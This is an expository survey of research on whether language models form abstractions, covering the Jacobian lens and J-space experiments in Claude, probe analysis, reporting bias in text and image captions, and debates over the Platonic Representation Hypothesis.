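Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, looked for intermediate ideas using a method that requires less compute than learning features. The method identifies a direction for each token in the vocabulary. Moving the activations slightly in that direction makes the model more likely to produce the token, either immediately or later.

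To find these directions, the researchers measured how a small change in one layer affects the end of the network. The Jacobian is the matrix that describes this effect. They averaged it over a thousand prompts, over the positions t at which they made the change, and over the current and all later positions t′:

J = average of ∂h_final(t′) / ∂h(t)

They could then score every token for a given activation:

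token scores = W × norm(J × h)

Here W is the matrix the model uses to turn its final activations into token scores, and "norm" is a rescaling step. The highest-scoring tokens are a readout of the activation. Averaging finds directions that make a word more likely across many different contexts, whereas a single activation may do so in one prompt for incidental reasons. The researchers call the method the Jacobian lens and the combinations of a few of its directions the J-space.

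A readout alone would have the same weakness as a probe. The researchers therefore also exchanged concepts inside the model. Let V contain the directions for two tokens, and let c be the activation's two coordinates along them. The exchange is

h′ = h + V(swap(c) − c)

If an activation has a coordinate of 4 for "spider" and 0.5 for "ant", the swap changes the "spider" coordinate to 0.5 and the "ant" coordinate to 4, and leaves everything outside these two directions unchanged.

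For the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the readout contains "spider" in the middle layers, although the word appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. Swapping "spider" for "ant" inside the model changes the answer from 8 to 6. If the swap had only pushed the model to output the new word, the answer would have been "ant". Across 50 prompts that required an unstated intermediate step, such swaps produced the expected new answer 54% of the time in Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

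The paper also has an example of rhyme. After "The soldier marched into the night", Claude completed the couplet with "the coming fight". When the researchers replaced the planned word "fight" with "light", the ending became "morning light". "Coming" had also changed to "morning", so the planned rhyme had affected the word before it.

A model can use a single direction to answer different kinds of questions. Exchanging the "France" direction for the "China" one changed the model's answers about the country's capital, language and continent. Of 192 exchanges involving countries, months, animals and numbers, 76 produced the expected answer. Doubling the strength of the exchange raised this to 101. Countries worked best and number words worst. Most failures occurred when the original concept had been weak in the readout, so the model may have represented it in another direction or calculated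 the answer in another way.

### Most of what a probe finds may be idle

Gurnee and colleagues also used the J-space to test an ordinary probe. For an intermediate concept such as China, they averaged the activations over prompts that implied it through different clues and asked different questions about it. They then subtracted the average for all the concepts and split the resulting direction into a part inside the J-space and a remainder. They swapped each part separately on 90 prompts.

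| What the researchers exchanged | Answers that changed as expected |
|---|---|
| Token directions from the Jacobian lens | 60% |
| The part of the probe inside the J-space | 61% |
| The rest of the probe | 28% |
| The rest, with the concept's J-space coordinates fixed at their original values | 6% |

The part inside the J-space typically accounted for 10 to 15% of the probe's variance but produced most of the effect. A probe can therefore find a real property of the activations and still consist mainly of information the model doesn't use for the task. The test also comes close to meeting all three parts of the strict definition. The concept is missing from the text, its representation combines prompts with different wording, and changing that representation changes the answer.

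Some abstractions are outside the J-space, however. Claude can break lines at roughly the right width, which requires a running count of characters. When it is simply continuing a text, no numbers appear in the J-space readout, and swapping one number for another in the J-space doesn't move the line break. If someone asks how long the line is, numbers appear and the same swap changes the answer. The model has the count in both cases but uses the J-space only when it has to report the count or calculate something from it.

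Researchers replaced Claude's internal representation of "Spanish" with that of "French" while it read a Spanish passage. When they asked for a famous author in the passage's language, Claude named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. When they asked it to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish.

In a broader test, the researchers removed the ten strongest J-space directions at each position across a range of layers, except those for words the model was about to output. When they used the widest range of layers, accuracy on questions with an unstated intermediate step fell almost to zero. Translations, summaries and sonnets also got much worse, but sentiment classification and multiple-choice answers hardly changed. Most next-token predictions on ordinary text changed much less than the answers to the multi-step questions. The predictions that did change depended on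 things like the topic of a medical paper or the nationality of the botanist behind a species name.

Claude therefore lost much of its ability to reason internally but still predicted ordinary text fairly well. As in the simpler experiments, the average loss is a poor guide to whether a model has abstractions.

### How well the workspace claim holds up

The paper's title refers to global workspace theory, which proposes that the human brain makes a small selection of its information available to many specialized processes at once. The J-space similarly contains few concepts at a time, and many parts of the network read from it. It accounts for at most 10% of the variance in the activations. The analogy is more disputed than the exchanges and matters less for the question of abstraction.

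Anthropic published responses from outside experts in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. The neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, who helped develop global workspace theory, call the work a landmark. But they say it has not yet been fully shown that information enters the model's workspace suddenly, all or nothing, as it does in the brain. Later experiments with artificially ambiguous words did find a sharp choice between two meanings from the middle layers on. Patrick Butlin and three colleagues consider the case for a workspace significant but not conclusive.

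Neel Nanda, who leads language model interpretability at Google DeepMind, is persuaded that models store intermediate results in a kind of working memory. His group replicated the core claims on an open model, Qwen 3.6 27B. He also considered a simpler explanation, that the direction for "Paris" might be roughly the direction for "France" plus a general direction for capital cities. Swapping out the direction for "France" would then partly change the answer directly, without any intermediate step.

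Gurnee and colleagues had tested this by exchanging either the intermediate concept or the answer at different depths. If exchanging the intermediate concept worked only because it contained some of the answer, both exchanges should take effect in the same layers. Exchanging the intermediate concept took effect earlier, by a median of about 17% of the network's depth. But Nanda found the two exchanges about equally effective on some prompts in Qwen, so the simpler explanation may hold for part of the data.

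Nanda is also less sure about the paper's evidence on languages. When Claude gave the Chinese opposite of "small", the readout contained the English words "big" and "bigger", and replacing them with "long" and "longer" changed the answer to the Chinese word for "long". The paper describes this as Claude, in some sense, thinking in English. Nanda points out that words with the same meaning probably have similar directions in every language, and that the English ones may score higher just because English is more common. The result would then show only that the two languages share a direction for the concept.

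The lens has no single direction for a concept that takes several tokens to name, and a readout of "spider", "legs" and "eight" doesn't show how the model relates them. Researchers can't make sense of some readouts. A concept's absence from a readout is therefore weak evidence that the model doesn't represent it.

### Why the middle layers are the most abstract

A language model's first layer receives little more than the identity of each token, and its last layer has to assign a probability to every possible next token. The layers between them are less constrained. *Layer by Layer* (Skean, Arefin et al., 2025) compared representations from different depths on 32 tasks that use a model's activations as a summary of a text. Intermediate layers consistently provided better features than the last layer, both in transformers and in state-space models such as Mamba. The paper explains this as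 a balance between discarding detail and keeping useful information.

The Jacobian lens shows a similar pattern. In roughly the first third of Claude's layers, the readouts are mostly noise, either because those layers contain no concepts that could be put into words or because the lens can't detect them. From about 38% to 92% of the way through, the readouts contain concepts that persist over several tokens. In the last few layers, they show the predicted next token instead.

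For example, when Claude Opus 4.5 calculates (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the number 21 reaches the top of the readout about 71% of the way through the layers. The next intermediate result, 42, follows about 8% later, and the answer, 49, reaches the top only in the final layers. The model doesn't write down 21 or 42, but they appear in the readout in the order the calculation requires.

Researchers can trace how this arrangement develops in open models whose developers published checkpoints, which are copies saved during training. *Suppressing Final Layer Hidden State Jumps in Transformer Pretraining* (2026) measured how far each layer moves the activations in two families of such models, Pythia and OLMo. The last layer's movement, or jump, grew steadily with training. A small model trained on 100 billion tokens had a jump of 1.93 when training took 20,000 updates and 7.24 when it took 200,000, so the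 number of updates matters as well as the amount of text. This growth is what one would expect if the last layer specializes in producing tokens, but the size of a jump doesn't show what the layer does.

*Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training* (2025) studied Pythia and OLMo models. During training, the effective number of dimensions in their representations collapsed, then expanded, then contracted again. The same three phases appeared throughout the network, so even layers that end up with different roles go through some of the same changes.

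The layers near an image model's output can specialize in the same way, which may be why a deeper decoder improved the masked autoencoder's representations. Testing only the last layer of a model that predicts words or pixels may therefore underestimate how abstract the model's representations are.

### Do models group things as people do?

Even if a model has concepts, they may differ from human ones. *From Tokens to Thoughts* (Shani et al., 2025) compares how people categorize 1,049 items with groups formed from the embeddings, or vectors, that language models assign to the words for those items. The human data come from psychology experiments of the 1970s, cover 34 categories, and include ratings of how typical each item is, since people consider a robin a better example of a bird than a penguin. The models include BERT and members of the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families.

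They measured the agreement between the two groupings with a form of mutual information corrected for chance. The models' groups matched the broad human categories fairly well. But the similarity between an item's embedding and its category's embedding correlated only weakly with human ratings of how typical the item was, so the models captured whether something is a bird better than how typical a bird it is.

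The study also compared how efficiently each set of categories compresses the items. It gives a set of categories a cost with two parts:

cost = I(X;C) + β × spread

I(X;C) is the mutual information between an item and its category, the spread is the average variation within a category, and β sets how much the spread matters. A good set of categories keeps the total low. If eight equally common animals are split into two groups of four, the first term is 1 bit. If each animal has its own group, the first term is 3 bits, but there is no spread. The models' groups had a lower total than the human categories, which Shani and colleagues attribute to the models' strong tendency to compress. They suggest that people accept a less compact system to keep distinctions that matter in context.

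This comparison favours the models because it measures spread as the distance between embeddings, which gives groups formed from those embeddings an advantage over categories that people developed for cooking, hunting or avoiding danger. Shani and colleagues call their measures a proxy and say they don't directly capture every aspect of human abstraction. The study also presents words in isolation, while many of the concepts found in Claude's middle layers arise only from a whole sentence. The typicality result doesn't depend on the cost formula, so it is the stronger evidence that the models' concepts are coarser than people's.

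### Which results come from next-token prediction on text

Current frontier models learn from more than text prediction. Many also learn from images, and after the first stage of training, developers use reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful outputs. A base model is the result of the first stage alone. Only base models trained only on text can show directly what next-token prediction on text produces.

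| Finding | Models | Training |
|---|---|---|
| Places and dates (Gurnee and Tegmark) | Llama 2 | Next-token prediction on text |
| Growing jump in the last layer (*Suppressing Final Layer Hidden State Jumps in Transformer Pretraining*) | Pythia and OLMo | Next-token prediction on text |
| Shared language features and planned rhymes (Lindsey and colleagues) | Claude 3.5 Haiku | Includes post-training |
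| Exchanged concepts (Gurnee and colleagues) | Claude Haiku, Sonnet and Opus 4.5 | Includes post-training |
| Concepts in readouts (Gurnee and colleagues) | A Claude base model | Next-token prediction, perhaps not only on text |

The strongest evidence that models use their abstractions therefore comes from models with mixed training, while the findings from text-only base models mostly concern what the activations contain or how they change. The study in the last row partly fills this gap. Gurnee and colleagues compared a finished Claude model with its base model and found that the base model already had a J-space. They conclude that next-token prediction is enough to produce one. However, their description of the base model doesn't establish that it learned only from text, and they don't know when in training the J-space appears.

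Post-training changed what the J-space contained. In one prompt, a user mentions taking 8,000 milligrams of Tylenol, a dangerous overdose, and says that the pain has gone. As the models processed the message, the finished model's readout included "unsafe" and "dangerous", whereas the base model's included "pain", "now" and "feels". Both models gave similar responses, but the assistant's judgement appeared earlier in the finished model. Such a judgement in a commercial model is therefore poor evidence of what text prediction alone produces, even if the J-space existed before post-training.

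Gurnee and colleagues suggest that the J-space consists of words either because the model can produce only words or because most of its input is words. If the first explanation is right, a language model that also generates images might develop a visual part of the J-space, and they propose testing this.

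## How much of the sensory world can be learned from text?

The concepts found in language models come largely from what people have written, and people seldom write down what their readers already know. This habit, called reporting bias, makes text a poor record of ordinary things. A model that treated frequencies in its training data as frequencies in the world would be wrong about how some things look.

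### Green bananas

Paik, Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues found in *The World of an Octopus* (2021) that the phrase "green banana" is 332% more frequent than "yellow banana" in Google's collection of digitized books. Suppose that nine bananas in ten are yellow and the rest green. To produce these counts, writers would have to mention the colour of a green banana about 39 times as readily as that of a yellow one. They have a good reason to mention green more readily, because to a reader who knows the proportions, "green" conveys −log₂ 0.1 ≈ 3.3 bits and "yellow" only −log₂ 0.9 ≈ 0.15 bits. Writers can therefore leave out "yellow" with little loss to readers who have seen bananas, but the word is not redundant for readers who haven't.

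Paik and colleagues tested whether language models inherit this bias. They found that books state a colour in only 5.6% of mentions of objects with one typical colour, such as carrots, compared with 20.3% for objects that come in any colour, such as shirts. They also asked people how often each of 521 common objects appears in each of 11 colours, and had models fill in the blank in sentences such as "Most bananas are ___". The models' answers had an average correlation of 0.63 with phrase counts from books, but only 0.40 to 0.43 with people's ratings.

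Paik and colleagues also trained small networks to predict colours from the models' representations. On new objects, the predictions correlated with people's ratings at 0.64 for CLIP, which had learned from captioned images, and at 0.55 for the best text-only model. They concluded that reporting bias inherently limits what a model can learn from text.

### Larger models learn the usual colour

The text-only models in that study had at most 1.5 billion parameters. In *Do ever larger octopi still amplify reporting biases?*, Liu, Eisenschlos and colleagues (2022) repeated the test with models of up to 540 billion parameters. The table shows how often each source chose an object's most typical colour. The two larger models saw five worked examples before each question.

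| Source of the answer | All 521 objects | 198 objects with one typical colour |
|---|---|---|
| Phrase counts in Google Books | 36.3% | 43.9% |
| RoBERTa, 335 million parameters | 37.6% | 42.9% |
| GPT-3, about 175 billion parameters | 63.1% | 82.3% |
| PaLM, 540 billion parameters | 64.9% | 80.8% |

The larger models did best on the objects whose colours writers mention least. The smallest PaLM model's answers correlated more strongly with the phrase counts (0.62) than with people's ratings (0.53), while the largest model's answers correlated more strongly with people's ratings (0.66) than with the phrase counts (0.60).

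Next-token prediction rewards a model for learning both what writers choose to mention and what is usually true. In a recipe or a novel, "green" deserves a high probability before "banana" because writers often mention that colour. After "most bananas are", the best prediction is the usual colour. A model can work this out from indirect evidence in text, such as a remark that green bananas need a few days to ripen. Liu and colleagues note that larger models may also have memorized longer passages that state the colour outright, which counts of two- and three-word phrases would miss.

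Models that also learn from images can make the opposite mistake. *When to Call an Apple Red* (2026) tested vision-language models, which accept both images and text, on pictures of familiar objects with the colour removed. The models often reported the object's usual colour anyway. They didn't make this mistake with plain shapes, which have no usual colour. People's knowledge of the objects did not affect their judgements of the pictures.

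*ColorBench* (2025) found that vision-language models' understanding of colour improves only weakly with size and depends mainly on the size of the language part. The paper suggests that the vision part may contribute little because developers have seldom tried making it larger, so the result is not good evidence that the knowledge comes from text.

### What captions leave out

Scale has helped less with models that learn to connect words with pictures. In *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics*, Kamath, Hessel and colleagues (2026) predicted from linguistic theory that people writing captions would rarely mention where objects are relative to each other, how many there are, what is absent, or what happens before or after the picture. Someone describing a photograph will write "a cat and a dog" rather than "a cat left of a dog", because the second suggests that the position matters.

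Researchers searched LAION-2B, a collection of two billion captioned web images, for words that express spatial relations, absence or counts, and checked samples by hand. They estimate that only 0.1% of the captions describe a spatial relation and 0.1% an absence, while 1.7% give a count. The word "black" alone appears in 3.2%.

Models trained on these captions did badly on what the captions omit. OpenCLIP models were shown a photograph of two household objects and four captions that differed only in the preposition. They chose the right caption 26 to 31% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing, and the larger models did no better than the smaller ones. When the right caption correctly described what an object was not, they scored 12 to 13%, about half the rate of guessing, because they tended to ignore the "not". Across 32 models that varied in size and amount of training, more computation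 didn't help with spatial or temporal questions and helped only slowly with counting.

The paper's title is stronger than this experiment can support. OpenCLIP learns by matching images with captions, which a model can usually do from the objects alone, much as Tian and colleagues' model matched videos by their backgrounds. Models that generate text did better. Qwen2-VL, with seven billion parameters, answered 98.3% of the spatial questions correctly, although nobody outside its developer knows how much of its training data described positions. Negation was still hard for every model in the study, but the commercial models date from 2024.

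Kamath and colleagues found that caption writers leave out details they can see and describe unless they are asked for them. They had people describe 100 photographs under different instructions. With the instructions from COCO, a standard set of captioned images, two captions contained a negation and two referred to an earlier or later event. When the instructions asked for such details, the numbers rose to 52 and 44.

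A text-only model can infer the usual colour of a banana from thousands of documents, even if none of them states it. A vision-language model needs pictures whose captions use the phrase "left of" to learn what it looks like. Kamath and colleagues fine-tuned a model on 26,000 examples, 39% of which involved counting, and its counting accuracy rose from 49.8% to 54.4%. The same amount of ordinary data raised it only to 50.7%.

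### Similarity between sensations

A model could learn the colour of every fruit without learning that orange is closer to red than to blue. In *Large language models predict human sensory judgments across six modalities* (2024), Marjieh and colleagues tested whether language models capture such similarities between sensations. They had the models rate how similar pairs of sensations are, based on descriptions in words, and compared the ratings with people's. The tests covered colour, taste and several properties of sound, including pitch and loudness. The models' ratings correlated with people's in all six modalities, and their colour ratings reproduced the colour wheel.

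A language model can learn the colour wheel from text even if no single document describes it. People call some sunsets orange and others red, and confuse turquoise with both blue and green, but hardly anyone confuses yellow with purple. These habits preserve the order of the colours in text, even though no sentence contains the sensation of colour. Testing a model on this order can show that it has the relations between sensations, but not whether it has anything like the sensations themselves.

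Text preserves some of these relations better than others. Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features of human concepts*, compared models with people's ratings of thousands of words. The ratings covered abstract features, such as how pleasant a thing is, and how strongly people experience it through each sense and through actions with each part of the body. Models agreed with people most on the abstract features, less on sensory features, and least on motor features. Models that had also learned from images were closer to people on the visual features.

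Models may do worst on movement because people can show each other how to tie a knot, so they rarely need to describe how hard to pull. But the study measured people's judgements about words, which may not reflect everything they know about movement. A model could match all the ratings for "bicycle" without having learned anything that would help it balance on one.

### Visual skill from code and mathematics

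Developers often build a vision-language model by connecting a vision encoder to a language model already trained on text. *Learning to See Before Seeing* (2025) examined what that earlier training contributes. In more than 100 controlled experiments with models of five sizes, the researchers varied the text used in the first stage of training, then added vision and tested the combined models.

They found that the language model supplies two separable abilities, one that helps the finished system perceive what is in an image and one that helps it reason about what it perceives. The reasoning ability came mainly from code, mathematics and academic writing, and it kept growing as models were trained on more of them. It also transferred to visual reasoning in general. They used these results to choose a mixture of text for training on a trillion tokens.

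Code and proofs rarely describe what things look like, so they can't have taught the models much about appearances. They are full of quantities, ordered steps and if-then relationships, and a model that learns to work with these can apply the skill to diagrams as well as programs. This transfer is therefore evidence that text teaches general methods, and much weaker evidence that text contains the information in images.

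*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) describes another experiment, which bears more directly on how things look. In this work, by Sharma and others, language models wrote code that draws pictures, and vision models trained only on those pictures learned decent representations. The language models had not been trained on images, so whatever made the pictures useful for training vision models had come from text.

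### Do models of text and images converge?

Huh and colleagues' much broader hypothesis is that neural networks trained on different data with different objectives are converging on one representation, a statistical model of the reality that produced all the data. An image and its caption are both projections of that reality. A model that has to solve more tasks has fewer suitable representations to choose from, and a larger model is more likely to find the best one. As models grow, their representations should therefore become more alike, even if one model has learned only from text and the other only from images.

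It is hard to compare a vision model with a language model directly, because their activations have different meanings and often different numbers of dimensions. Huh and colleagues compare instead which items each model treats as similar. They take a set of captioned images, give the images to the vision model and the captions to the language model, and find the k nearest neighbours of every item in each model. If Nᵃ(i) and Nᵇ(i) are the two sets of neighbours for item i, the score for that item is

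sᵢ = |Nᵃ(i) ∩ Nᵇ(i)| / k

The alignment of the two models is the average score over all items. Suppose the set contains an orange, a lemon, an apple, a basketball and a tiger, and k is 2. The orange's neighbours might be the basketball and the lemon in the vision model, and the lemon and the apple in the language model. One of the two neighbours matches, so the orange scores ½. If the apple's neighbours are the lemon and the orange in both models, the apple scores 1.

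Huh and colleagues ran this test on 1,024 captioned images from Wikipedia, with ten neighbours for each. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) reports a later run, in which the vision model DINOv2 and a language model with three billion parameters scored 0.135. On average, the two models had 1.35 neighbours out of ten in common. That is clearly more than the 0.1 or so expected from unrelated models, though most neighbours still differed.

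Huh and colleagues based their case for convergence on a trend across models. Language models that needed fewer bits per byte to predict web text were more closely aligned with vision models, and the relationship was roughly linear. Models that captured more of the redundancy in text thus also grouped captions more like a vision model groups pictures. CLIP's vision encoders had the highest alignment, as one would expect of models that had learned from captions. Among 78 vision models, those that did well on more tasks were also more closely aligned with each other.

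Phillip Isola, one of the researchers behind the hypothesis, told Quanta Magazine (2026) that half the community considers it obvious and the other half "obviously wrong". Several groups have since re-examined the measurements.

### Removing agreement by chance

In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) identified two reasons larger models can appear more alike even when they are not. First, global measures of similarity can rise with the number of dimensions in the models' representations. Centered kernel alignment (CKA), for example, compares the two models' complete tables of similarities between items. Its expected value is above zero even for unrelated models, and it increases with the number of dimensions. Second, comparing every layer of one model with every layer of the other and reporting the best match tends to give deeper models higher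 scores, because more layers mean more chances of a lucky match.

To correct for both, they shuffled the captions among the images many times and recorded the best match each time. Let τ be the score that only 5% of the shuffled comparisons exceed. The calibrated score is

s_cal = max((s − τ) / (1 − τ), 0)

A raw score of 0.30 with a threshold of 0.20 thus becomes 0.125, and a perfect score stays at 1.

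Gröger and colleagues applied this to 204 pairs of vision and language models on the original 1,024 images. For CKA, the correlation between alignment and the language model's ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45. For shared neighbours it stayed near 0.85, because the chance level of that measure depends on the number of neighbours and items, and hardly at all on the models. The distances between nearby items also did not match across models. They therefore proposed a weaker "Aristotelian" hypothesis that models converge on which items are neighbours. They found the same pattern between language models and video models if the video models were large enough.

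*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) cites this work in arguing that the apparent alignment may partly reflect spurious correlations. This objection is fair for the uncalibrated global scores, but the agreement on neighbours remained in the test designed to remove such correlations.

### A thousand images or fifteen million

Koepke and colleagues question how much that agreement means. Ten neighbours out of 1,024 items are the nearest 1%, and in a set that small the nearest items are often not very similar. When they enlarged the set to 15 million captioned images, the score for ten neighbours fell from 0.135 to 0.008. The score stayed about the same when they also enlarged the neighbourhoods to 1% of the set, but each neighbourhood then held 150,000 items, so the models share only a rough sorting.

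A made-up example shows how this can happen without any change in the models. Suppose every item in a collection is one of 100 kinds of object. Each picture also shows the object's pose, which the caption omits, and each caption names a brand, which the picture doesn't show. With 1,000 items, there are ten of each kind, so an item's nine nearest neighbours in both models are the other nine of its kind, and the score is 1. With 100,000 items, there are 1,000 of each kind. The nine nearest neighbours are now those with the most similar pose in the vision model and those with the most similar brand in the language model. The two sets overlap only by chance, and the score falls to 9/999, or about 0.009. Comparing all 999 nearest neighbours instead of nine would bring it back to 1.

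Koepke and colleagues found much the same in real examples. In the larger set, a vision model might retrieve a car in the same pose, while a language model retrieves a caption about the same model of car. Agreement between two vision models, or between two language models, fell much less as the set grew. The scoring method therefore doesn't fully explain the fall in agreement between vision and language models, since models that learned from one kind of data do agree on fine details.

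The upward trend also depended on the coarse comparison. With a million images and ten neighbours, better language models were no longer more closely aligned with DINOv2, but the trend returned when the neighbourhoods grew to 1% of the set. In smaller tests with up to 100,000 items, better language models were slightly more aligned with a video model and no more aligned with an audio model, perhaps because the captions for sounds were so short.

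Recent language models have not continued the original trend when ability is measured by tests of reasoning and knowledge. For models stronger than those in the 2024 study, the old trend line predicted alignment worse than assuming the average alignment for every model. The trend partly held on two measures closer to next-token prediction. This makes some sense, since a model can improve at arithmetic without learning anything about how pictures resemble each other.

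Short captions could explain the remaining gap, so Koepke and colleagues generated descriptions of up to 500 words for photographs of 1,000 kinds of object. Longer descriptions increased the agreement between vision and language models, but only up to 100 to 250 words. The researchers then ranked all pairs of photographs by similarity in each model. The agreement between a vision model's ranking and a language model's was 51 to 58% of the agreement between two vision models' rankings.

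They conclude that the two kinds of model agree on broad categories but arrange the details within them differently. This fits less well with their finding that, within single categories, vision and language models agreed 77 to 85% as much as two vision models did. That shortfall is smaller than the one for the ranking as a whole.

### Neighbours, trees and distances

In the autumn of 2026, *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* by You, Jang and colleagues argued that the Aristotelian view had mixed up two questions. Measuring shared neighbours is local and ignores exact distances, while CKA is global and depends on them, so either property could explain a difference between their results.

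They therefore added a global measure that ignores distances. For each model, they found the minimum spanning tree, the set of links that joins all the items with the smallest total length, and then counted the links that two models' trees shared. After calibration, this overlap also grew with the models' ability. When they required the lengths of the shared links to match as well, the trend weakened, and it flattened further as the requirement got stricter. In their view, models converge on which items belong together, both nearby and across the whole set, but much less on how far apart the items are.

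*From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026) showed that the tree measure is less global than it appears to be, because it mostly repeats the comparison of nearest neighbours. A minimum spanning tree always contains the link from each item to its nearest neighbour, and these links made up about 88% of those shared by the two trees in the pairs of models studied. The trees shared more of the other links than chance would produce, but with no established trend with model size.

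Shi and colleagues also found that calibration can remove a real trend along with the false one, because the chance level of the best-matching layer can rise with model size. In one family of language models, calibration changed the correlation between size and CKA from 0.68 to −0.85. When they calibrated a fixed middle or final layer instead, CKA still rose with size. Whether models converge globally is therefore an open question. Shi and colleagues agree with Koepke and colleagues that comparing neighbourhoods of a fixed size in a larger set tests finer details, and say this accounts for at least part of the fall in the score.

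### What convergence would show

Even complete convergence would be limited to what images and text share, because a model can't learn from one what only the other contains. In the invented collection, a picture and its caption share the kind of object, which is log₂ 100 ≈ 6.6 bits. The pose is only in the pictures and the brand only in the captions, however many of each there are. Huh and colleagues accept this limit, noting that touch could convey the shapes of objects but not their colours, so models that learn from different senses might never become identical.

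The alignment score doesn't measure how much information text and images share, though. Suppose the captions in the invented collection also described the pose, but the language model gave more weight to the brand. Its nearest neighbours would stay the same, and the score would stay low, even though the captions now included the pose. Huh and colleagues cite an experiment in which a single linear layer connected a vision model to a language model well enough for the language model to answer questions about pictures. One model can evidently pass a good deal of information to another even when their nearest neighbours differ.

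Agreement between models also would not show that both are right. *Reality and Practice* accepts the measurements but points out that, in Huh and colleagues' own mathematics, models converge on how often things occur together in the data. Photographers, like writers, tend to record some things and leave out others. If people neither photograph nor describe the back of a refrigerator, two models could agree perfectly about kitchens while both lack information about that part of them.

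How much text shares with sensory data also depends on what people choose to write. As Koepke and colleagues remark, someone could in principle type out the value of every pixel, and the text would then contain the whole image. Ordinary text could also include more than it does, since the caption writers mentioned absences only when asked. But at about one bit per character, a 1,000-word description carries roughly 6,000 bits, far too few to specify every detail of a photograph. To measure what such a description can preserve, Koepke and colleagues suggest having one model describe an image in words and another rebuild the image from the description alone.
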